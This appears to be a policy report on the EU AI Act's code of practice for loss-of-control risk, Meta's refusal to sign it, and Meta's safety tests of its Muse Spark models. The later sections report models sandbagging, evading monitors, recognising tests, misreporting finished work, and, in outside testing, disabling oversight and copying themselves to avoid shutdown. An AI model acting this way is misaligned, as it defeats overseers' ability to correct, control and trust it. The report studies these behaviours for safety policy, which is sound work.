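By the day of release, Alder must give the AI Office a Model Report. Alder may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that Alder is acting in good faith and Alder sends an interim version without delay. In the report, Alder justifies its decision to proceed, lists the conditions under which that justification would fail, and gives the evaluation results. Alder also describes how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which is directly relevant to the second scenario.

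For each relevant evaluation Alder must attach at least five random samples of what went in and what came out. Five samples will usually miss a rare behaviour. If Alder-4 did something alarming in 1% of test runs, the chance of at least one such run among the five would be about 5%:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

Alder must therefore also include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. But Alder selects the initial samples, so the AI Office relies on Alder to notice such runs.

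After release, Alder monitors the model through user feedback, usage logs and the model's reasoning, if that reasoning is hidden from outsiders. It gives independent researchers free access for testing and normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. If Alder-4 is among its most capable models on the market, Alder updates the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

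The first report on a serious incident is due within days of Alder learning that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

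Loss of control has no reporting deadline of its own. If Alder-4 copied its weights out of Alder's systems, Alder would have five days to report it. If the model resisted a shutdown for an hour and did no damage, this would probably count as a near miss. Alder would then have to consider whether the event undermined its case for release and, if so, update the Model Report, with no fixed number of days to do it. If the model concealed what it had done, the reporting period would start later.

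The public learns much less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this for limiting outside scrutiny of safety practices.

### The exemption for similar models

The most important exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose Alder later releases a cheaper version, Alder-4 Mini. To use the exemption for loss of control, Alder must foresee no materially different scenario, find that Mini scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Alder then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk or have to give researchers free access to study Mini. If the exemption covers every identified risk, Alder doesn't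 have to provide the six-monthly updates either.

The exemption from outside evaluation works better for weapons than for loss of control. A model that knows less chemistry than its predecessor is unlikely to be more help with a chemical weapon. But two models with equal benchmark scores can behave differently when someone tries to shut them down, because their training differed. The exemption doesn't cover models with known differences of this sort, but a developer that skips the outside evaluation is less likely to discover them.

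The reference model also need not have had a full assessment. A developer can use any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, if it knows enough about that model and has no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable. A frontier developer will rarely be able to use the exemption for its newest flagship, because that model normally outscores all earlier ones. The exemption will therefore mainly cover smaller versions.

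Two other exemptions are narrower. Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed Model Reports. A model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download is exempt from the security measures, since there would be little to gain from stealing it.

### Whether developers outside the Code must assess loss of control

The Code does not oblige a developer that has not signed it to take these steps, but Article 55 still requires the developer to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The article doesn't list the risks. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* shows that the 2026 amendments left the quoted wording unchanged.

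The AI Act's preamble comes closer to naming loss of control. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, "international approaches" have identified a need to pay attention to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and, separately, to models that copy themselves or train other models. In EU law, a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot create a duty on its own.

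Those who think the assessment is mandatory can argue that Article 55 covers every "possible" systemic risk and that recital 110 shows the legislators counted problems of control among them. Loss of control also fits the Act's definition of systemic risk well, because the danger grows with a model's capabilities. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and if most leading developers test for loss of control under the Code, a developer that doesn't will struggle to meet that standard. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* adds that the necessary evaluations should take place in particular before a model first reaches the market. CSET likewise regards the Code as a signal of the depth and rigour that regulators might expect from developers who choose to comply by other means.

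The opposing reading is that the legislators could have named compulsory risks in Article 55 but did not, and that a voluntary code cannot add duties for companies that refused to sign it. If Recital 110 made the risks it mentions compulsory, that would include bias and disinformation, which even signatories don't have to treat as systemic in every case. A developer might also argue that its model is too limited to cause a systemic risk by escaping control, because the definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market.

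The definition leaves some room for such arguments. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law by making systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, an analysis of a draft of the Code, identifies two interpretations of the term, with difficulties over where a risk originates and how far it affects the EU's internal market. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions have "more than one reasonable interpretation".

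Even the second reading requires some assessment, because a developer can't show that loss of control is not a possible systemic risk of its model without examining the question. In practice, the two readings differ mainly in when the assessment may stop. A developer might justify a short analysis for a model just above the compute threshold that can't act on its own, but would find one much harder to defend for a model like Alder-4, which runs software unattended and helps to build its successor.

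A company that has not signed the Code has more freedom in how it assesses loss of control. It can do without tiers, random samples or six-monthly reports if its own method is adequate, but it must still carry out adversarial testing. If it leaves loss of control out of the report on its own measures that it sends to the European Commission, the Commission will probably ask why.

### A six-point test for any developer

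The chapter's main requirements reduce to six points, which apply as well to Meta, which signed nothing, as to xAI, which signed this chapter:

1. The developer always assesses loss of control for its most capable models. Testing for one ingredient, such as the ability to automate AI research, earns partial credit.
2. It has written scenarios that lead from a particular source to a particular harm, including at least one in which people gradually stop supervising the model.
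3. It tests both what the model can do and what it tends to do, and explains how it dealt with the possibility that the model recognised the tests.
4. It states measurable acceptance criteria before it has the results, along with what it will do if a model exceeds them. A promise that senior staff will weigh the risks does not meet this point.
5. Evaluators who are independent of the developer test for loss of control in particular, with access to a version of the model that has few safeguards.
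6. The regulator receives the full results and the public receives at least a summary of them.

Failing one of these points does not in itself breach the Act. Outsiders can check the first four mainly from published safety frameworks and test results. They can check the fifth only if the developer or the evaluator discloses the work, and they usually cannot check half of the sixth because reports to the regulator are confidential.

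## Why Meta refused to sign

Meta opposed the Code months before the final text existed. On 4 February 2025, at a Meta event in Brussels, Joel Kaplan called the future Code "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). The drafters had published two of their three drafts by then. In January, eight digital-sector lobby groups had told the Commission that the Code would add requirements the AI Act does not contain. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, also criticised the draft, calling it a "step in the wrong direction" (Quinn, *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*).

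The Act's negotiators made the opposite complaint about the third draft, objecting to its treatment of fundamental rights. They wrote in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European commissioner responsible for AI, that narrowing the law through a code was undemocratic and "creates legal uncertainty". Four months later, Kaplan also complained of legal uncertainty, but for nearly opposite reasons.

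### The companies' request for a delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code came out, executives of European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, hosts the letter and the list of signatories.

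Press counts of the signatories ranged from 44 chief executives, in SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025), to nearly 50, in Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The initiative's own list has 58 names. It includes Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, but also several trade associations and many start-ups.

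Some governments also wanted a delay. Poland had suggested a pause in early June and the Czech Republic had called for at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Helzer and Torres (2025) declared the US Chamber of Commerce's strong support for the Polish proposal, arguing that the Act's language was too broad and its obligations unclear. Campaigners opposed a delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) urged full enforcement and noted that civil society had long criticised the Code as heavily influenced by industry.

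The Commission refused to move the deadlines, which left the Code in an awkward position. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the Code had to clarify a law from the Commission's previous mandate while the new Commission's priority was to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive. The companies later got part of what they wanted when the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the duties for general-purpose models started on time.

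### Kaplan's statement and the Commission's reply

Kaplan announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, in a post of six sentences that UGGC Avocats reprinted. He opened with "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and said that Meta had carefully reviewed the Code and would not sign it. He then made three claims:

- The Code introduces legal uncertainties for model developers.
- It contains measures that go far beyond the scope of the AI Act.
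- This over-reach will "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that want to build on them.

Meta's statement does not mention loss of control or any other risk, and it does not name any chapter or measure of the Code. Meta therefore rejected the commitments on loss of control without saying publicly whether it objected to them. It could have signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as xAI did two weeks later, or tried to sign only the other two.

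Kaplan supported his argument with the companies' letter, which he attributed to "over 40 of Europe's largest businesses". The version of his post in TheFly's *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* puts the number at 44 and names Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP. Airbus and BNP Paribas signed the letter, but Bosch, SAP and Siemens AG are not on the initiative's list. The list does include Siemens Energy, which is a separate company. The missing firms had made similar complaints elsewhere. Bosch's chief executive warned in June that too much regulation could slow Europe down, according to PYMNTS' *Bosch CEO Warns Overregulation Could Stall Europe’s AI Progress* (2025), and Allen (2025) covered Siemens and SAP in *Tech Giants Siemens and SAP Urge Pro-Innovation AI Regulations in Europe*.

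More importantly, the letter is weak evidence about the Code. Its signatories objected to the Act and its timetable. They can't have been objecting to the final version of the Code, because they wrote that it had "yet to be released". Reuters (2025) noted on the day Meta refused that one of them, the French developer Mistral, had since signed the Code.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that developers that did not sign the Code would have to demonstrate compliance by other means and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* repeated a Commission spokesperson's comment to Politico that the Code was a voluntary tool but "a solid benchmark". Neither reply addressed Kaplan's claims about the text.

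### Does the Code create legal uncertainty?

Kaplan has a point, because several of the Code's commitments depend on terms that a developer and the AI Office could interpret differently, such as "appropriate" scenarios for loss of control or a safety margin of unspecified size. Signing also gives no presumption of conformity, and according to the Code's statement of objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory therefore takes on detailed commitments but could still be found not to comply with the law.

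But refusing leaves Meta with more uncertainty, since it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code clearly reduces doubt in places. For example, Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code turns this into deadlines of 2 to 15 days. Companies may find these deadlines burdensome, but the deadlines are clearer than the wording of Article 55.

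Kaplan's argument is stronger as a concern about mismatches between the Code and the Act. A developer could follow the Code faithfully and still break the law if the Code requires less than the Act, as the Act's negotiators said of the third draft. If the Code requires more, the developer does work that the law does not require. The Commission has found the Code adequate, which makes the first problem unlikely but does not address the second. That finding does not bind the Court of Justice, however.

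Lawyers and scholars largely agree that there is uncertainty, but they tend to trace it to the Act rather than the Code. Carey's work on systemic risk and Winter's remark that key provisions have several reasonable interpretations both concern the Act. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, was also speaking of the Act when he complained in July 2025 that it ignored industry's need for certainty, according to SiliconANGLE. In February 2026 a legal commentary, Mondaq's *Europe's AI Rulebook Is Taking Shape, But The Technology Is Not Waiting* (2026), blamed growing uncertainty on the Commission's missed deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, which has nothing to do with the Code.

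The timing is also slightly odd. Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that the Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on the same day as Kaplan's post. Kaplan did not mention the guidelines, which settled some practical questions, including how much computing power makes a model general-purpose.

### Does the Code go beyond the AI Act?

Kaplan gave no examples for this claim. The measures he is most likely to have meant concern copyright, outside evaluation and how a company runs its risk management.

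| Subject | What the Act's articles require | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | A policy to comply with EU copyright law, including respect for opt-outs | Keep crawlers off known piracy sites, reduce infringing output, handle complaints |
| Evaluation | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Fixed deadlines for the first report |
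| Risk management | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A written framework, risk tiers, named internal responsibilities |

The Code's copyright commitments add to existing law to varying degrees. The commitment to avoid piracy sites adds little, because the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining already depends on lawful access to the material. The commitment to prevent infringing output is more contentious. Courts have not settled how far developers are liable for what users generate, but signatories agree to act as though they bear at least some of the responsibility. The contact point for complaints is clearly an addition, but it is easy to provide. The demand that probably matters most to an American company comes from the Act itself and applies whether or not the company signs the Code. Under recital 106, developers should have a policy that follows EU copyright law wherever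 they train their models.

Outside evaluation is the clearest example in Kaplan's favour. Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A developer reading only the Act could reasonably conclude that its own staff may do all the testing, whereas outside evaluation is the norm under the Code.

Some of the Code's safeguards are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they assume that the developer keeps control of the model. Once the weights are public, Meta cannot monitor what people do with copies on their own computers, give vetted users access before everyone else, or withdraw a model that thousands of people have saved. Securing the weights against theft is also useful mainly before they are published.

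Part of this difficulty, however, comes from the Act, which removes the open-source exemption for models with systemic risk and directly imposes the duty of cybersecurity. The Code also makes some allowances. Developers of open-source models can deal with infringing uses by warning against them in their documentation, and can look for misuse in public forums and code repositories without access to users' logs. Giving outside researchers access takes no extra work if they can download the model. Kaplan's complaint in February about open-source models was therefore partly right about the safety measures, but it applied as much to the Act as to the Code.

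The drafters' answer is that the Code has to contain things the Act does not, because its purpose is to supply the detail that Article 55 leaves out. The recitals of the Safety and Security chapter also allow other methods if a developer can show that they are at least as safe and more efficient. And the Code cannot add to anyone's legal duties, because developers may decline to sign it.

This answer is convincing for incident deadlines and risk tiers, which are ways of doing what the Act already requires, but less convincing for external evaluators. The legislators mentioned internal testing as one possibility, and the drafters made external testing the default. The drafters had a good reason, because a company has an interest in finding its own model safe, but they were making a policy choice rather than clarifying the Act. Making the code voluntary does not fully solve the problem either,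 because the AI Office could come to expect the same practice from companies that don't sign.

Kaplan's "far beyond" is still an exaggeration, and the Code may fall short of the Act on fundamental rights, since the final text only partly addressed the negotiators' complaint. The two criticisms are compatible because the Code adds a great deal of procedure but concentrates the compulsory work on a few extreme risks. Trade associations and companies have been the main public supporters of Kaplan's criticism. UGGC Avocats, by contrast, called it "regrettable in a way" that the Code was only voluntary.

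### Will it hold back AI in Europe?

Kaplan's last claim is a forecast, and he offered no figures to support it. It also overlooks that a voluntary code can only hold back companies that sign it or feel pressed to follow it anyway. If Meta stays outside the code and its models still arrive late in Europe, the cause must be the Act, some other EU law or Meta's own choice.

Meta has withheld models from Europe, but for reasons that predate the Code. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. That dispute was mainly about data protection, but it makes credible the general worry that regulation can lead a large developer to skip the European market, leaving European firms without a model they could have built on.

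The worry has less support when applied to the Code in particular. The Code places no duties on businesses that build on a model, and its Transparency chapter is meant to help them, so any harm to them would have to be indirect, through later releases or higher prices. Outside evaluations could plausibly delay a release by some weeks, though a developer can run them alongside its own tests. Most of the leading developers signed and kept selling their models in Europe, which counts against a word as strong as "throttle", but nobody can observe how quickly they would have released models without the Code.

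European executives still complain about EU technology law in general, as they did in 2025. The Stack reported that in 2026 the heads of Mistral, SAP, ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens said Europe was "still debating regulation" while others had moved on to building. They met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in Brussels. Kaplan was therefore right that many European businesses share his frustration.

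### Google had similar worries and signed

On 30 July 2025, twelve days after Meta's refusal, Google's Kent Walker announced that the company would sign. He thought the final text was better than the earlier drafts but remained concerned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe through departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets. His argument was similar to that of Meta's Joel Kaplan but much more specific.

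The objections alone therefore do not explain Meta's decision, since Google held much the same view of the text and still thought signing was worthwhile. Comments from other companies suggest some reasons to sign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company wanted "to find a way to be supportive" and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. OpenAI regarded the Code as a workable way to meet the rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

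All three sell AI services to European businesses, whose lawyers are likely to ask whether the supplier complies with the Act. Meta earned its money from advertising and gave its main models away, so it had fewer such customers to reassure. This is an inference from the companies' business models, and none of them has given this explanation.

### Motives that Meta did not give

Meta's open-weight releases are the best supported of the other explanations, because Kaplan raised them himself in February 2025. But he left them out of the July statement, and Mistral signed even though it also publishes the weights of many of its models.

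Copyright litigation may also have made signing less attractive to Meta, without being the deciding factor. When Kaplan wrote his post, authors were suing Meta in California for training its models on books from pirate libraries, and a promise to keep away from piracy sites would have been uncomfortable during that case. But Anthropic was also facing a lawsuit over pirated books, and it signed the whole code, including the Copyright chapter.

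American trade policy may also have influenced Meta's refusal, though no public document shows that it did. China Daily reported that the US government and US technology companies had both lobbied the EU to delay the Act. Meta may have expected the US government to object if the EU fined it, which would make refusing look safer. But Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, even though they could have expected the same protection.

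### What Meta has agreed to elsewhere

Meta does not reject all voluntary commitments. In July 2023 it and six other companies accepted a set of AI safeguards brokered by the Biden administration. Some of the safeguards called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing, O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press.

Meta was slower than other AI developers to accept testing by the US government. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let a centre in the Commerce Department test their models before release, but Meta had not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House urged Meta to join in June. In August Meta attended a White House meeting on a new voluntary framework for vetting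 models, whose text the administration did not plan to publish, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

On 29 September 2026 Meta and five other companies signed a White House accord, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the accord's lack of legal force with the fines the EU can impose. Meta has at least accepted the principle that outsiders should check its work, although an external auditor is not the same as an independent evaluator who tests a model for loss of control.

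Meta has been willing to sign an EU AI code tied to enforceable rules. In July 2026 it was one of nearly 200 organisations, including Google and OpenAI, that signed the code on labelling AI-generated content, MLex's *Meta and Google join nearly 200 organizations* (2026) reported. Like the general-purpose AI code, that code is voluntary but supports binding duties in the AI Act, and companies that don't sign may face more scrutiny, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). The maximum fine for breaching the underlying duties is also the same.

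The labelling code also adds detail to the Act, which requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026), signatories also promise two layers of marking for images and video, a detection tool that is free for most users, and immediate deletion of whatever people submit to it. If Meta objected in principle to codes that go further than the Act's wording, it should have objected to this one. Instead, Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the signature as a continuation of Meta's existing work and warned only about "additional regulatory complexity". Google signed the labelling code with a similar warning, as it had done with the general-purpose AI code a year earlier.

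Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy in Europe, did not mention the general-purpose Code, and PPC Land treated the 2025 refusal as still in force. As of early October 2026, Meta has given no public sign of reconsidering, and it has never published a list of the measures it considers excessive.

Meta probably responded differently to the two codes because of what each requires. Labelling affects a product after Meta has built it. It also helps Meta's main business, since more than 8 million advertisers were using its AI tools to make adverts by early 2026 and many of them have their own labelling duties. The general-purpose Code affects what data Meta may collect for training, who tests the finished model and whether Meta may release it. Judging by what it has and hasn't signed, Meta prefers to make those decisions itself.

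## How Meta assesses loss of control without the Code

When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, its Frontier AI Framework, first published on 3 February 2025, covered cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. Meta added loss of control as a third area on 7 April 2026, according to the change log of the framework's second version, titled *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. For the first eight months that the Act's duties applied, Meta's framework therefore had no method for assessing a risk that every signatory of the Safety and Security chapter must assess.

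The second version also allows Meta to keep developing a model that reaches its "critical" threshold, and to release one that reaches "high", if it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk far enough. Meta had previously promised to do neither. However, a model now reaches the thresholds more easily, because it generally counts as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, not only if it would "uniquely enable" one. Meta is therefore more likely to have to add safeguards and less likely to have to abandon a model.

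### Which failures count

Meta counts a situation as loss of control only if people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off an AI system that could have serious effects on the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. This is narrower than the Code's definition, which also covers temporary losses.

For weapons and cyber-attacks, Meta starts from a catastrophe and works back to the abilities that would let a model contribute to it. For loss of control, Meta thinks many of the eventual harms are impossible to foresee, so it instead looks for controls that would have to fail in most catastrophic scenarios. It has settled on two, which are testing a model before release and monitoring it afterwards. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a model stopped performing as intended.

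| Control that fails | Scenario | Abilities that would make it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them | Doing an AI researcher's typical work alone and consistently |
| Testing before release | A model's behaviour in tests no longer predicts its behaviour in use | Recognising a test and its purpose, and adapting answers to it |
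| Monitoring in use | A model disables or corrupts the monitoring | Recognising the monitoring and interfering with it |
| Monitoring in use | A model evades the monitoring by adapting its behaviour | Recognising the monitoring and producing output that appears compliant |

Meta can test whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated or gets a forbidden action past a monitor, although nobody can test directly whether a model will one day cause a disaster.

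Meta's framework covers only harms that are devastating, that nobody could currently cause without general-purpose AI, that are immediate or irreversible, and that follow a route Meta can simulate. Meta concedes that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually, and it deals with those outside the framework.

Meta lists two further failures of control only as "emerging" outcomes, which it is studying but has not yet built into its ratings. In one, people gradually lose the ability to supervise AI because they have come to depend on it. In the other, a model escapes containment, for instance by copying its weights elsewhere or acquiring money and computing power. The Code lists self-replication and power-seeking among the sources of loss-of-control risk, but under Meta's framework, skill at self-copying does not by itself raise a model's rating for that risk.

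### From test scores to a rating

Meta tests in two stages. The first consists of fairly simple "capability checkpoints", and the framework gives three examples:

- completing software tasks, alone and consistently, that would take a professional two hours or more;
- performing very differently on selected safety or capability tests, in an experiment designed to bring this out;
- carrying out a second, conflicting task without doing the main task much worse.

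A model that reaches none of the checkpoints gets the lowest rating, "moderate or lower". If it reaches any of them, Meta runs harder tests to see whether the model can do the research of a senior engineer at Meta, and whether it can deceive tests or monitors without detection. If Meta cannot rule out the ability to deceive with reasonable confidence, that also counts against the model. This is sensible because a model that hides an ability well looks the same as one that lacks it.

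Meta would also consider AI progress to be accelerating dangerously if, within 18 months, models reached the top scores on at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's publication.

The results lead to one of three ratings, which Meta assigns before it takes safeguards into account:

- "Moderate or lower" means that the model could not substantially contribute to any of the scenarios. Meta may deploy it.
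- "High" means that deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta may deploy it only with safeguards that it has tested and that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
- "Critical" means that further development could itself contribute to a scenario, or that deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot prevent this in the planned setting. Meta may continue only if safeguards bring the risk down, and it must restrict access to the weights as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

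Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the rating, and either of them can approve a deployment.

Meta adds two example limits on a model's tendencies, which apply once the model has reached certain checkpoints. It should score at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. It should also take harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which the model runs a fictional company's email and can protect its goal or avoid replacement only through blackmail, espionage or letting someone die.

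A limit of 50% is lenient, since a model could choose harm in nearly half of these cases and still pass. The designers removed every ethical way out of these contrived cases, so the score does not predict behaviour in ordinary use. But other companies' models had already scored zero when Meta published its first results.

### The tests of Muse Spark

Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower". It rated the chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards.

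To test whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research, Meta gave it real software problems that would each take a person more than an hour. It solved 42.9% of them. Meta treats a score of about 50% as a sign that a model has a foundation for automating such research. In 30 selected machine-learning competitions, the model reached medal level 15.8% of the time, below Meta's threshold of 60%. It had 24 hours for each competition but submitted after about four on average.

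On a third benchmark, Muse Spark beat the best published human results in 5 of 20 research tasks, though not on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat them in 5. Muse Spark was therefore weaker than its rivals at much of the engineering, but not clearly worse at occasionally producing a strong research result.

Meta tested monitoring with SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete a main task and a hidden side task while a second AI model watches for misconduct. Without the monitor, Muse Spark completed both tasks in 36.2% of runs. This fell to 8.8% when the monitor could see the model's actions and answers, and to below 2% when it could also read the model's written reasoning. This was partly because the model often finished the hidden task and then abandoned the main one.

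These results are reassuring, but Meta's benchmark is again weak. Meta treats a success rate below 60% under monitoring as a sign that the monitoring works, so a model that got past its monitor in half of all attempts would meet the standard.

Meta also tested sandbagging, or deliberate under-performance. It instructed Muse Spark to do badly on chemistry and biology questions but to answer general knowledge questions normally. The model's scores fell by about 32 percentage points on chemistry and biology and hardly changed on general knowledge. The drop grew to about 37 points when Meta told the model that it was being monitored. A simple monitor that read the model's reasoning caught more than 90% of the sandbagging.

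It matters more whether a model would deliberately underperform without being told to. Meta told Muse Spark that too much biological knowledge would get it shut down immediately. The model's scores fell by 3.6 points on average, with statistically significant drops on two of six sets of questions. It reasoned about hiding its ability in 15.2% of answers, up from 2.2% under a milder warning. In the body of its report, Meta calls this "emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging", which fits the numbers better than the statement in its summary that under-performance "does not significantly surface" under pressure.

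In behavioural tests, Muse Spark scored 89.1% for honesty on MASK but took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases on Agentic Misalignment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in about 51% of cases. Muse Spark's rate was just under Meta's example limit of 50%, but its margin of error extended to 52.5%. Meta pointed out that the assistant did not yet let the model act as an autonomous agent, so the model could not take these actions in actual use.

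The timing of that limit weakens it further. Meta dated the framework 7 April and announced the next day that its evaluations had cleared the model, so it must have had some results when it published the limit. An outsider cannot tell whether Meta chose 50% before or after seeing the score of 47.7%.

### What Apollo Research found

Meta also had Muse Spark tested by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. When Apollo gave the model a goal but no strong pressure to pursue it, the model misrepresented or concealed something in 8% of runs on average. The rate reached 30% on impossible coding tasks, where the model falsely claimed to have finished.

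Apollo then strengthened the incentives by giving Muse Spark a goal, along with company messages revealing that the developers wanted something else and would shut the model down. Muse Spark tried to disable the oversight system at rates that Meta calls "significant" but does not quantify. In a similar scenario, it often copied itself to another server and replaced its intended successor.

These experiments lacked realistic monitoring and security, so they reveal little about whether Muse Spark could escape from Meta's own computers, but they do show that it would try to under some conditions. The self-copying result comes closest to the common idea of an AI escaping control. Meta reported it among its emerging outcomes and did not use it directly in the loss-of-control rating because the company considered the methods too immature.

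Apollo also reported the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as an alignment test in its written reasoning, sometimes naming Apollo, and gave this as a reason to behave well. Apollo warned that this made its results on the model's tendencies hard to interpret, because good behaviour might be a response to the test.

Meta used another AI model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Meta then compared runs with and without these signs, and found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations. In one of them, Muse Spark correctly declined to answer 82% of the time when its reasoning showed suspicion and 57% of the time otherwise. Suspicion was much more common on public benchmarks (17.6%) than on Meta's unpublished ones (1.0%), perhaps because the training data included material about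 the public ones.

Meta concluded that the model's awareness of being tested had a limited effect and did not change its rating. This conclusion is fairly convincing for the chemistry and biology tests, where the model voiced suspicion in at most 2.1% of answers, but less so for tests of honesty and alignment. The method misses any suspicion the model does not write down, and Meta cautions that other differences between the runs could hide a real effect.

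### The two later models

In June, Meta released a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several AI agents to reason at greater length. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), the company ran far fewer tests on this version because people could use it only through a chat window and could not give it tools. Meta did not repeat the tests of AI research or monitoring.

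Meta did repeat the sandbagging test, but the model's safety training interfered with the results. When threatened with discontinuation, the model refused 55.9% of one set of questions about dangerous pathogens, up from 2.1%. Meta attributes this to caution, since the model's reasoning treated the threats as attempts to trick it. But a refusal hides an ability just as a wrong answer does. Meta had avoided this problem with the original Muse Spark by testing a version without refusal training, but it did not do so here. The rating remained "moderate or lower".

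Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July. Meta sold outside developers access to it and let them connect it to tools, so the tests of autonomous behaviour now applied to a product in use. The results come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) and the two earlier reports:

| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |
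| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | not run | 1.1% |
| Both tasks completed while a monitor reads the reasoning (SHADE-Arena) | below 2% | not run | 6.8% |
| Stealth challenges solved | 1 of 4 | not run | 2 of 4 |
| Situational-awareness challenges passed | 4 of 11 | not run | 7 of 11 |

The new model behaved much better in tests but was also more capable of evading control. In the situational-awareness challenges, a model must discover unexplained restrictions on a computer and work around them, which is close to what disabling a monitor would require. Meta's summary table omits the earlier model's SHADE-Arena score, so the increase on that test is easy to miss. If the two set-ups were the same, the rate more than tripled, though it remains low.

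Meta again rated the risk "moderate or lower" because, it said, the model lacks the necessary combination of capabilities and tendencies. As models become more capable, that conclusion depends more on their tendencies. The best evidence about these is the fall in harmful actions from 47.7% to 1.1%, but the model's output expressed awareness of being evaluated in about 79% of runs, and its behavior was significantly different in those runs.

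Meta adds that "even when aware" the model took harmful actions in only about 4% of runs. This figure is inconsistent with the others, because 4% of 79% is about 3% of all runs, well above the overall 1.1%. Perhaps the 4% applies to the runs in which the model voiced no suspicion. The model would then have taken harmful actions less often when it recognised a test, although the rate would be low either way.

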